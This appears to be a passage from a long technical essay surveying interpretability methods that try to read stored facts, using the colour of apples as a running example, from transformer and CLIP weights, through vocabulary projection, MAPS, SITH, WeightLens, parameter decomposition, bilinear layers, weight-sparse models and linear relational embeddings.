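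Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, explain why weights need translating. They compare a network to a compiled computer program, which keeps all its instructions but loses its variable names. A weight can show that one neuron excites another, but that means little unless we know what the two neurons respond to.

### Words from a feed-forward block

If $k_i$ is the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$, the term $W_{\text{out}}\,f(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$ that a feed-forward block adds to $x$ equals

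$$\sum_i f(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i.$$

So the block is a collection of key-value pairs, 3,072 of them per layer in the smallest GPT-2. (These keys are weights, whereas the keys in ROME were activations.)

Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that each value vector favours certain next words. To find them, one takes the dot product of the value vector with each token's unembedding vector and sorts the tokens by score. Suppose the value vector is (2, −1), and the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "red", (0.5, 0.5) for "green" and (−1, 1) for "pie". The scores are 2, 0.5 and −3, so when this key-value pair is active, it pushes the output towards "red", slightly towards "green" and away from "pie". The input determines how strongly it pushes, but not the order of the words.

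Geva and colleagues tested such readings on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They ran the model on its training text to find the passage that activated each key most strongly, then compared the next word in that passage with the top word for the corresponding value. In layers 1 to 10 the two words almost never matched. From layer 11 agreement rose to 3.5 per cent, which is low but far above the 0.0004 per cent that random guessing would give. Agreement was much higher for some pairs. For example, one value in layer 15 favoured "part", and "part" was the next word in 92 per cent of the 50 passages that most activated its key.

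Even a correct reading of every value would not give the block's output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 pairs, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the block's top word was not the top word of any single pair. For example, if one pair gives "crimson" 3 points and "red" 2, and another gives "scarlet" 3 and "red" 2, "red" has the highest total, with 4.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to all of a transformer's weights, including the keys. Multiplying a key by the embedding matrix shows which words' vectors would activate that key most. An inspector could search for a key-value pair with "apple" high on the key's list and "red" and "green" high on the value's. Such a pair would be the closest thing to an entry for apple colour. But by layer 8, say, the earlier layers have changed the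 vector at "apple", so it may no longer activate a key that the original embedding would.

Two results from Dar and colleagues also bear on Ramsey and colleagues' argument that networks with the same knowledge need not share any feature describable in terms of weights. Dar and colleagues compared two copies of BERT, a Google language model, that had started training from different random weights. When they expressed both sets of weights in terms of the vocabulary, each layer of one copy matched the same layer of the other. They also trained a GPT-2 model further on film reviews and translated only the changes in its weights into words, which turned out to be words that express opinions about films. This before-and-after comparison is close to the fairer version of the 1990 experiment. But both results concern whole layers or broad topics rather than individual facts.

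### What an attention head does to "apple"

Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Before a head combines the vectors at different positions, it multiplies them by a matrix $W_{VO}$. The proportions depend on the text, but $W_{VO}$ does not. With vectors written as rows, as is usual for attention, one can therefore multiply it by the embedding matrix $E$ on one side and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ on the other:

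$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,W_U.$$

The result has a row and a column for every token. The number in row "apple" and column "red" measures how strongly the head promotes "red" when it attends to the bare embedding of "apple".

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, built a method called MAPS on this table. For a relation such as country to capital, they collect word pairs like France and Paris, and count how often the second word is among the highest entries in the first word's row. The cutoff is the top 10 for most models and relations, and the top 25 for the Llama models, which have larger vocabularies. They treat a head as implementing the relation if at least 15 per cent of the pairs pass. In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented at least one of the relations tested. When Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads with random matrices of similar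 size and spread, five met the threshold in GPT-2 XL and none did in the five other models.

Elhelo and Geva then checked the static scores against what the heads do when the model runs on prompts such as "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals but only 0.49 for products and the companies that make them. When they removed the highest-scoring heads for capitals, up to 150 of them, Pythia 12B's accuracy at naming capitals fell from 97 per cent to zero. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 95 per cent, and removing the capital heads did not hurt accuracy on other relations. The heads they had found by arithmetic on the weights were therefore ones the model needs for this task, although they had to query the model to show that.

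MAPS runs part of the network for most models, so it is not purely static. Elhelo and Geva first passed the embeddings through the first feed-forward block of every model except Llama-3.1 70B.

None of the 20 relations concerns colour, so the apple example is hypothetical. Suppose the ten highest words in a head's row for "apple" are "pie", "juice", "red", "orchard", "cider", "green", "tree", "fruit", "Mac" and "crisp". "Red" and "green" would both count as hits, meaning that the head makes them more likely when it attends to something close to the embedding of "apple".

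An inspector would have to look at other entries to interpret that as information about the colour of apples. If "blue" scored as high as "red" in the same row, the head might promote colour words for anything. It might simply favour "red" if that word also scored high for bananas and limes. A head that handles the colours of things should link banana to "yellow" and lime to "green". Even then, the link from apple to "green" might come from "apple green", the name of a shade. One of the relations in MAPS links words to compounds like this, as in "hot" and "hotdog".

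The scores also could not show which meaning of "red or green" the network represents. A head that promotes both colours would give the same output whether the network represents some varieties as red and others as green, or every apple as having patches of both. Comparing "Granny Smith" with "Red Delicious" would help, but $M$ has rows only for single tokens. Elhelo and Geva had to run the models to find that heads identified from single-token names usually behave similarly on longer ones.

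Other heads may also counteract the one being inspected. In Pythia 12B, 31 heads promote a country's capital and five suppress it. One head can therefore have a high score for apple and "red" even if the network rarely outputs "red" for apples.

MAPS has a second version for inspectors who don't know which relation to look for. It picks the 30 tokens whose vectors a head amplifies most, lists the top five words for each, and asks GPT-4o whether they show a pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that maps "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In a study with human judges, GPT-4o was right 80 per cent of the time about whether a pattern was present. This version could in principle reveal a colour head to someone who had not thought to check apples, if fruits were among the words the head amplified most.

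### Splitting a head into directions

One can also take a head apart without choosing any words. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) do this to CLIP with a method called SITH. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. The image network is a transformer that treats patches of the picture as tokens. Gentile and colleagues studied the last four of its 24 layers in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, an open version of CLIP.

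SITH starts with a standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition:

$$W_{VO} = U\Sigma V^\top = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction that the head reads from, each $v_i$ is a direction it writes to, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the link. The head measures how much an incoming vector overlaps with $u_i$, multiplies by $\sigma_i$, and writes that amount of $v_i$. So the decomposition expresses the matrix as an associative memory with perpendicular keys that come from the matrix itself.

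They need not be the keys that training used, however. Applied to the orthonormal fruit memory, the decomposition gives this:

| Strength | Key | Value (red, green, yellow) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.49 apple + 0.87 lime | (0.27, 0.96, 0) |
| 1.00 | banana | (0, 0, 1) |
| 0.54 | 0.87 apple − 0.49 lime | (0.96, −0.27, 0) |

The decomposition recovers banana as stored, but not apple or lime, because it also makes the values perpendicular, and the stored values for apple and lime share green. It instead gives a mostly green direction and a red-but-not-green direction, neither of which belongs to one fruit. The three terms still add up to the right matrix, but the apple fact is divided between two of them.

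The next step is to name the directions. SITH maps each $v_i$ into the space that CLIP's images and texts share, and compares it with the vectors that CLIP's text network produces for phrases from ConceptNet, a collection of about 1.35 million everyday concepts. The nearest phrase alone could mislead, since a direction for "a red apple" might match only "apple" or only "red". SITH therefore builds up the direction from several phrases. It picks the closest one, works out what remains unexplained, and looks for a phrase that fits the remainder $r$. For a phrase with vector $\gamma$, the score is

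$$\gamma\cdot r + \lambda\,\bar{s}(\gamma),$$

where $\bar{s}(\gamma)$ is the phrase's average similarity to those already chosen. The second term favours phrases that belong together. After each choice, SITH recalculates how much of every phrase to use, and never allows a negative amount.

Each head has 64 pairs of directions, which makes 4,096 pairs across the four layers. In head 8 of the last layer, the strongest writing direction consists of "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16), "red and white factors" (0.15), "scarlet reds" (0.15) and "red background" (0.14). This is a convincing case of finding red in a network's weights. But its paired reading direction is yellowish, with phrases such as "yellow green color", and has nothing to do with apples. The head's next pairs link orange to purple, yellow to blue, light green to orange, and brown to a mixture of yellow and blue.

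The component that links yellowish to red also links the opposite of yellowish to the opposite of red, because reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged. The head therefore doesn't simply turn yellow things red. SITH uses only positive amounts of each phrase, so a list of phrases describes just one end of an axis.

Gentile and colleagues judge the labels by fidelity, the cosine similarity between a direction and the version rebuilt from its phrases, and by coherence, GPT-5-mini's rating of how well the phrases fit together. Taking the nearest phrases gives coherent lists but rebuilds the directions poorly. Without the $\lambda$ term, the rebuilt directions are more accurate, but the phrases are often unrelated. SITH's lists are a compromise between coherence and fidelity. Some directions can't be rebuilt exactly even with 50 phrases, and fidelity is lower in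 earlier layers. Still, when Gentile and colleagues replaced the writing directions in the last layer with the rebuilt versions, CLIP classified images in four collections almost as accurately as before.

Editing the weights tests the labels derived from them more strictly. The Waterbirds dataset includes pictures of birds on the wrong background, such as a seabird in a forest, and CLIP tends to rely on the scenery when classifying them. Gentile and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to pick out the directions whose phrases concerned backgrounds or locations, then set their strengths $\sigma_i$ to zero. Accuracy on the hardest group of pictures rose from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent, as expected from the labels, whereas deleting the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1.

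Other edits had smaller effects. One suppressed directions for nudity, violence and similar content so that CLIP would return safe results for unsafe queries. The success rate rose only from 38.9 to 40.4 per cent for unsafe picture queries and from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent for unsafe text queries. Perhaps the feed-forward parts and the earlier layers, which the edit did not change, also carry these concepts. Amplifying directions relevant to a classification task improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

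### Descriptions of features from their weights

In a language model, researchers can also get the directions by training a second network, called a transcoder, to approximate the output of a feed-forward block. The transcoder uses thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any given input. Each feature has one vector that determines what activates it and another that it adds to the output. Transcoders are related to sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers.

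*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes these features with a method called WeightLens. It multiplies a feature's input vector by the embedding matrix and keeps only the words whose scores stand out sharply. It also multiplies the input vector by the output vectors of features in earlier layers, and adds the words of any that connect to the feature unusually strongly. For example, a feature in layer 5 might get the word "apple" from a feature in layer 2. WeightLens then runs the model and discards every word that does not activate the feature. Multiplying the feature's output vector by the unembedding matrix shows which words the feature promotes.

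Researchers usually describe a feature by collecting passages that activate it and asking a language model what the passages have in common. The table compares such descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, with WeightLens descriptions for about 250 features per layer of Gemma-2-2b. Clarity measures whether someone can use the description to write text that activates the feature. Purity measures whether the feature responds strongly only to what the description names. Both run from 0 to 1.

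| Layer | Clarity, WeightLens | Clarity, Neuronpedia | Purity, WeightLens | Purity, Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 21 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The weight-based descriptions were clearer but less pure in all four layers. A feature that WeightLens labels "apple" would probably respond to the word, but outside layer 21 it would also respond strongly to much else. Strengthening a feature rarely pushed the model's output towards the concept in its description, whichever method had produced the description, and no score on this measure exceeded 0.05. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think changing one feature has little effect because similar concepts are spread over many features and layers.

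WeightLens also leaves many features without a description. It found words that passed the check for 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2b and 25.4 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. The others mostly depend on context, and no list of words can capture what activates them. Activation-based descriptions also did badly on those features.

### Where the labels come from

Multiplying matrices produces numbers, so every word in these results has to come from somewhere else.

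| Method | Source of the words | What has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | The model's list of tokens | Nothing |
| MAPS | The token list, with word pairs or GPT-4o to identify the relation | Usually the first feed-forward block |
| SITH | Phrases from ConceptNet | CLIP's text network, and its image network for one correction |
| WeightLens | The token list | The model, to train the transcoder and to check the words |

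Vocabulary projection has the best claim to being static, because the token list it relies on comes with the model and can be read without running anything. But the weights alone don't show which words they link. Without the list, an inspector could do the same multiplications and find that token 5,000 leads to tokens 812 and 1,940, but couldn't tell that the three tokens were "apple", "red" and "green".

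Taking labels from the vocabulary also limits what an inspector can find. Elhelo and Geva note that MAPS is likely to miss idioms and anything to do with position in a sentence, because pairs of tokens cannot express them. SITH's much longer list allows finer labels. Gentile and colleagues found that CLIP's directions could be rebuilt better from ConceptNet's phrases than from three smaller lists, one of which excluded near-duplicates such as "cherry red" and "scarlet red". But Räz's complaint about fixed lists still applies, since a concept missing from the list can appear only as a mixture of others.

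Gentile and colleagues call SITH data-free, which is true of its decomposition but not quite of its labelling. To interpret the weights of CLIP's image network, SITH uses recorded outputs from CLIP's text network, which has to process every phrase. It also subtracts an average image vector to correct for a systematic gap between image and text vectors. Gentile and colleagues computed this average from CC12M, a collection of captioned pictures. An inspector doesn't need pictures of apples to find red, but someone must already have run the image network on a large set of pictures.

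Voss and colleagues get their labels from the network itself. They use feature visualisation, which generates an image to show what a neuron responds to, and then examine the weights between the neurons they have identified. This method needs no word list, but it requires running the network.

Another option is to train a language model to read the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes Weight Oracles, language models trained to do this, with ordinary code used for the steps that don't involve raw weights. They reportedly simulated small transformers with up to 99 per cent accuracy on cases held back from training. However, simulating a transformer means working out what it would do with a given input. Asking the simulation what colour apples are would still be a behavioural query, carried out on a copy of the network, and it need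 not reveal how the network represents apples.

### From "red" to "apples are red"

The vocabulary seems to fix the meaning of directions mainly near a language model's input and output. The value vectors that Geva and colleagues could read were near the output, where the unembedding soon translates them into words. WeightLens finds many word-based features near the input, where the embedding has just supplied the vectors, but far fewer in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. In the middle layers, a network can use any coordinates that its later layers can convert.

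Suppose the unembedding vectors for "red" and "green" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a middle layer writes (0, 1). Projecting this vector onto the vocabulary gives "green". But if a later layer adds $(b-a,\ a-b)$ to any vector $(a, b)$, it swaps the two numbers and the network answers "red", so the projection gives the wrong label even though it was computed correctly. An inspector could fix this by including the later layer in the calculation, but in a real transformer that layer is not a single matrix.

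Non-linear steps are one reason concepts are hard to read from the weights alone. Voss and colleagues often multiply the weights of successive layers together and skip the function $f$ between them, which shows how a neuron depends on others several layers back. They warn that this fails for neurons that detect a boundary between fine and coarse texture in either direction. In the simplest version, two units compute $f(a)$ and $f(-a)$, where $f$ sets negative numbers to zero, and a third unit adds the results. The third unit responds to any large value of $a$, positive or negative. With $f$ left out, the sum is $a - a = 0$, so the unit appears to ignore $a$.

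Transformers also centre and rescale the vectors that enter each part. Dar and colleagues ignore this step, arguing that it changes a vector's length but not its direction. Gentile and colleagues point out that centring does change the direction, and adjust the weights to account for it.

Attention causes a different problem, because $W_{VO}$ determines what a head copies but not which words it attends to. To answer "The colour of an apple is", a head at "is" has to attend to "apple". Dar and colleagues show that the weights governing this choice can also be written as a table of word pairs. But the table's row for "is" describes only the word itself, and by the middle layers the vector at "is" may also carry the information that the sentence is about colour. MAPS leaves these weights out, and its scores are sometimes less accurate as a result. In Pythia 12B, the correlation between the static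 score for copying names and what heads did was 0.86 when each head could attend only to the name, and 0.57 when heads could attend to the whole prompt.

Even a perfect translation of every direction would not show how the concepts are related. If SITH described a direction as half "apple" and half "red", Chalmers's problem with "kill humans" would return, because the sum of two vectors does not record what is said to be red. Word-pair tables come closer because they map "apple" to "red". But the same entry could reflect a belief about apples or a habit of writing "red" near "apple". Elhelo and Geva can call a head's operation "country to capital" only because they, or GPT-4o, recognise the pattern in a whole set of pairs. Similarly, the pattern for apples would have to cover many other fruits before anyone could call it colour, and it would be least able to explain exceptions such as green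 apples.

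## Splitting weights into parts, and training networks with readable weights

Singular value decomposition divided the apple fact between two terms because it uses only the matrix, and nothing in the matrix shows that apple and lime are separate inputs. One remedy is to also use the inputs, and split the weights into parts that the network needs at different times. Another is to train a different kind of network, with weights that are simpler from the start.

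### Parts that only some inputs need

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism, perhaps spread over many neurons and several layers. They argue that if we write all the network's weights as one long vector, the mechanism is a vector of the same length, and the whole network is the sum of such vectors. Removing the mechanism's vector should change the output when the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

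Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), searches for vectors like this. It starts with a set of candidates $P_1, \dots, P_C$ and adjusts them by training until they roughly add up to the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c.$$

Many sets of vectors have the right sum, so APD adds two more requirements. First, each input should need as few components as possible. For every training input, APD estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the $k$ most influential ones, and trains those to reproduce the original output. Second, each component should be simple, so APD penalises components that cover more layers, or more directions within a layer, than they need to.

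In the orthonormal fruit memory, the three terms that built the matrix meet these requirements. An apple input needs only apple's term, because the other two contribute zero. The terms from the singular value decomposition have the same sum, but apple and lime each need two of them. A search for the smallest number of parts per input should therefore recover the apple fact as a single part.

It succeeds only because it gets the keys from the inputs. Suppose the same matrix never received apple or lime alone, only the two blends of them that the singular value decomposition uses as keys. That decomposition would then need just one term per input, so APD should prefer it. The weights are identical in the two cases, so the split depends on both the weights and the data. If the data never involved apples, the apple term could end up anywhere in the sum without making any output worse.

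APD is expensive, since each component is as large as the whole network, and someone has to choose $k$ in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead split each weight matrix into outer products like those in the fruit memory. There can be more of these subcomponents than the matrix has dimensions. A small trained network estimates each subcomponent's importance $g$ for a given input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

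$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training penalises high importance but also requires the output to stay the same for every choice of $r$. Removing the unimportant parts in random combinations is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If two parts cancel each other out, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting one does.

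Both teams tested their methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them, much as the crowded fruit memory fits three keys into a plane. Singular value decomposition can find at most two terms in a matrix that does this, but both new methods found five, one per input. APD's components were about 10 per cent too small, while the later method's were almost exactly the right size.

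APD and the later method disagreed about a network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per function. For the matrix leading out, APD also found about 100 parts, but the later method found a single block that every input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect, and now think APD was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. But the later method also broke up the block when they set the penalty on importance too high, and the reconstruction then got worse. Someone inspecting a real network would have no known answer to check such settings against.

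### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a full language model for the first time. The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about half as many as the smallest GPT-2. To make the test harder, the new version also searches for the removals that damage the output most. It split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these mattered on at least some text, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

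The clearest parallel to apple colour is the prompt "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this prediction to two main pathways. One starts at the embedding of "princess", passes through feed-forward subcomponents in the first layer, and reaches an attention subcomponent in the last layer, which carries the information to "lost". Removing the final subcomponent on this path changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway detects the verb "lost" and favours pronouns that could follow it.

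With only six subcomponents, the model still makes this prediction, giving "her" a probability of 0.895. This is higher than in the original model, which suggests that some of the omitted subcomponents favour other words. When Bushnaq and colleagues required the prediction to hold even if the other subcomponents were removed in ways chosen to disrupt it, the set grew to 150. Even then, the worst removals they found lowered the probability to 0.443, so the larger set is still incomplete.

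The decomposition as a whole is also approximate. When the model ran with only the subcomponents of nonzero importance, its prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached after 12 per cent of its training. A 20-step search for supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal would do harm changed the output moderately, and after a 160-step search the output had little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks may not be desirable, but the result means that some of these subcomponents matter in combination.

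Once the weights are split, some questions can be answered with little further data. For example, one subcomponent in the second layer responds to "it" and another to forms of "to be". Multiplying their weights shows that they interact strongly, so the layer attends from "is" back to "it". But the signs of a subcomponent's two vectors are arbitrary, as they were for SITH's directions, so the weights don't show whether an interaction usually increases or decreases attention. Bushnaq and colleagues took the signs from average activations on text.

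### Layers that multiply pairs of features

An inspector can't read a normal feed-forward block's response to every input directly from its weights, because of the nonlinear function $f$. A bilinear layer leaves out $f$ and multiplies two linear results instead:

$$W_{\text{out}}\,[(Ax)\odot(Bx)],$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues made the case for such layers in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), where an MLP is a feed-forward network.

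Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the rows of $A$ and $B$, and $w_i$ the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$. The layer's contribution to the score of an output word with unembedding vector $u$ is

$$\sum_i (u\cdot w_i)(a_i\cdot x)(b_i\cdot x) = \sum_{j,k} Q_{jk}\,x_j x_k.$$

The numbers $Q_{jk}$ depend only on the weights, and each one gives the exact effect of two input features occurring together. Suppose three entries of $x$ record whether the text mentions an apple, mentions a lime and asks about colour, and that the score for "green" is

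$$0.4\,x_{\text{apple}}\,x_{\text{colour}} + x_{\text{lime}}\,x_{\text{colour}}.$$

An apple adds 0.4 to "green" if the text contains a question about colour, and nothing otherwise. An inspector can read that condition from the weights without choosing an input, which is not possible with the table for an attention head.

However, this works only if the inspector knows which entry stands for apple. The usual way to simplify $Q$ without that knowledge is to rewrite the score as a weighted sum of squares. In this example, there are two squares:

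$$0.54\,(0.26\,x_{\text{apple}} + 0.66\,x_{\text{lime}} + 0.71\,x_{\text{colour}})^2 - 0.54\,(0.26\,x_{\text{apple}} + 0.66\,x_{\text{lime}} - 0.71\,x_{\text{colour}})^2.$$

This equals the original expression, up to rounding, but both squares mix apple with lime, so an exact split doesn't guarantee that each piece corresponds to one fact. Deeper networks are harder to read, because a second bilinear layer can multiply as many as four of the original entries together, and attention also moves information between the layers. The method also works only on existing models that use bilinear layers.

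### Transformers with most weights at zero

Another way to make weights readable is to have far fewer nonzero ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model has few input and output connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

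Gao and colleagues then looked for the part of the model responsible for each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. Their pruning method learns which neurons and channels it can switch off while the model still performs the task well. A channel is one entry of a vector inside the model. To switch off a neuron, the method freezes it at its average value over the training text. The few neurons and channels that remain, together with the nonzero weights that connect them, form a circuit.

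The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first feed-forward block, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and a second becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's result to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. Suppose the attention score is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark then gets $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or 94 per cent, of the attention, so the copied number is clearly positive or negative. A positive number favours closing with a double mark, and a negative number favours a single one.

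A second circuit shows that such an account can predict mistakes. The model determines how many square brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with the wrong number of brackets. It did, even without pruning, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

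Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models with similar prediction error on the training text. At any given level of task performance, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

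The evidence for the circuits is also weaker than the neat diagrams make it look. Freezing a neuron at its average is a lenient test of whether it matters. A stricter test would replace the neuron's value with any value it has on real text, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass it.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. They studied the sparse Python model, two models that Drori (2026) trained on simple stories (one sparse, one ordinary), and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model with about 70 million weights.

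They set one feed-forward weight to zero, ran the model on a large sample of text, and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed at each token. They kept the tokens that together accounted for 90 per cent of the change, with eight tokens of context on either side of each. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, then proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short computer program. Under one such rule, a weight in the Python model matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

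Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then removing it only where the rule applied. Suppose the rule is "the token is a number", and removing the weight everywhere raises the prediction error by 10 units. If keeping the weight only at numbers reduces that increase to 1 unit, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. If keeping it everywhere else reduces the increase to 9 units, the opposite rule recovers 10 per cent. The score is the smaller of the first percentage and 100 minus the second, which here is 90. They required a score of at least 75. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of all tokens, so a rule that picked tokens at random would score at most about 50.

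They also scored each rule on text that wasn't used to choose it. In the strictest test, a weight passed only if its average over ten fresh samples was reliably high. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | Fresh text | Ten fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
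| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, higher than the 9.6 and 15.0 per cent in the strictest test. Either way, most nonzero weights in the sparse models remained unexplained. The sparse models' advantage over ordinary models still seems solid. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim replaced Gemini with three other language models, the rates varied by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four networks stayed the same.

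Some failures may reflect the limits of the rules. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit matters inside an open string. Rules that used only the current token scored at best −98 for it, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the rules check the eight preceding tokens raised the score to 83. Rules about tokens also can't express meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and they describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

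Sparsity made the weights easier to explain, but the zeros were still the only weights anyone could interpret without running these models. Gao and colleagues named their neurons by watching when they became active. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared the model's outputs with and without each weight, which is a behavioural query repeated over a whole body of text. Gao and colleagues hope that inspectors who know what the neurons stand for could eventually trace circuits from the connections alone. This seems realistic for the circuit that closes strings, whose main parts have only 41 connections in total. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283, which Gao and colleagues expect to be too many to trace without examples of the task.

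### Apple colour in an ordinary network

None of these studies found a stored fact like the colour of apples. The sparse models learned from Python code and simple stories, and the largest language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is about 90 times smaller than GPT-J, one of the models in which Meng and colleagues edited facts. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. But the ordinary model had only four layers, and the researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to change.

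An advantage of parameter decomposition for discovery is that nobody has to name a proposition first. The method needs only a broad sample of text, so someone could find a component that matters only when the text depends on the colour of apples, even if they had never thought to look for it. However, this requires running the network many times, on a sample that includes text about apples.

But there may be no such component. In the princess example, the attention that carried the information forward was active on almost every token, and one of the feed-forward subcomponents also responded to many female names and to some unrelated text. A model could handle apples the same way, with general components for colour questions and a "red" component that it also uses for cherries. The only part specific to apples might then be the word's row in the embedding table, as in the small networks that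 Ravfogel and colleagues trained. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose that table, which holds about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights.

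## Looking up a chosen fact in the activations

An inspector who already has a question, such as what colour apples are, can skip the search for components. They can run the network on "apple", stop partway through the layers, and check whether the vector at that position contains the colour. This is a recorded run, so the inspector doesn't have to read the network's answer. But the vector also contains other information about apples, so the inspector needs a way to pick out the colour and turn it into a word.

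### A linear map from fruit to colour

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a translation of this kind. They divide a fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as apple, outside colour and red. Let $s$ be the activation at the last token of the subject in an early or middle layer. Let $o$ be the final vector at the end of the prompt, which the unembedding matrix turns into the next word. When the prompt asks about colour, the layers in between compute $o$ from $s$ in a complicated, nonlinear way. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a much simpler formula could replace them:

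$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b.$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. The matrix $W$, the vector $b$ and the number $\beta$ are the same for every fruit. Another relation, such as a country's capital, has its own $W$ and $b$.

The matrix comes from derivatives. Suppose for a moment that $s$ and $o$ are single numbers. For a cherry, $s$ is 2 and $o$ is 5, and a small change in $s$ changes $o$ three times as much. The straight line through that point is $5 + 3(s-2) = 3s - 1$, so $W$ is 3 and $b$ is −1. A fruit with an $s$ of 2.2 gets 5.6. With real vectors, the slope becomes a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues computed the Jacobian $J_i$ for eight subjects and took averages:

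$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i (o_i - J_i s_i).$$

In GPT-J, $W$ has about 17 million entries, but eight examples can determine them because each Jacobian describes how the network responds to a change in any direction. An ordinary linear regression on the same number of examples reproduced the network's answers less well. The averaged slopes were too small, so Hernandez and colleagues multiplied them by $\beta$ (2.25 for GPT-J).

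They judged the map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often it gives the same top word as the full network for subjects outside the eight. Causality measures whether the map can also run backwards. To make the network treat an apple as yellow, one takes $o'$, the final vector for a banana, and calculates the change to the apple's activation that should produce it:

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o).$$

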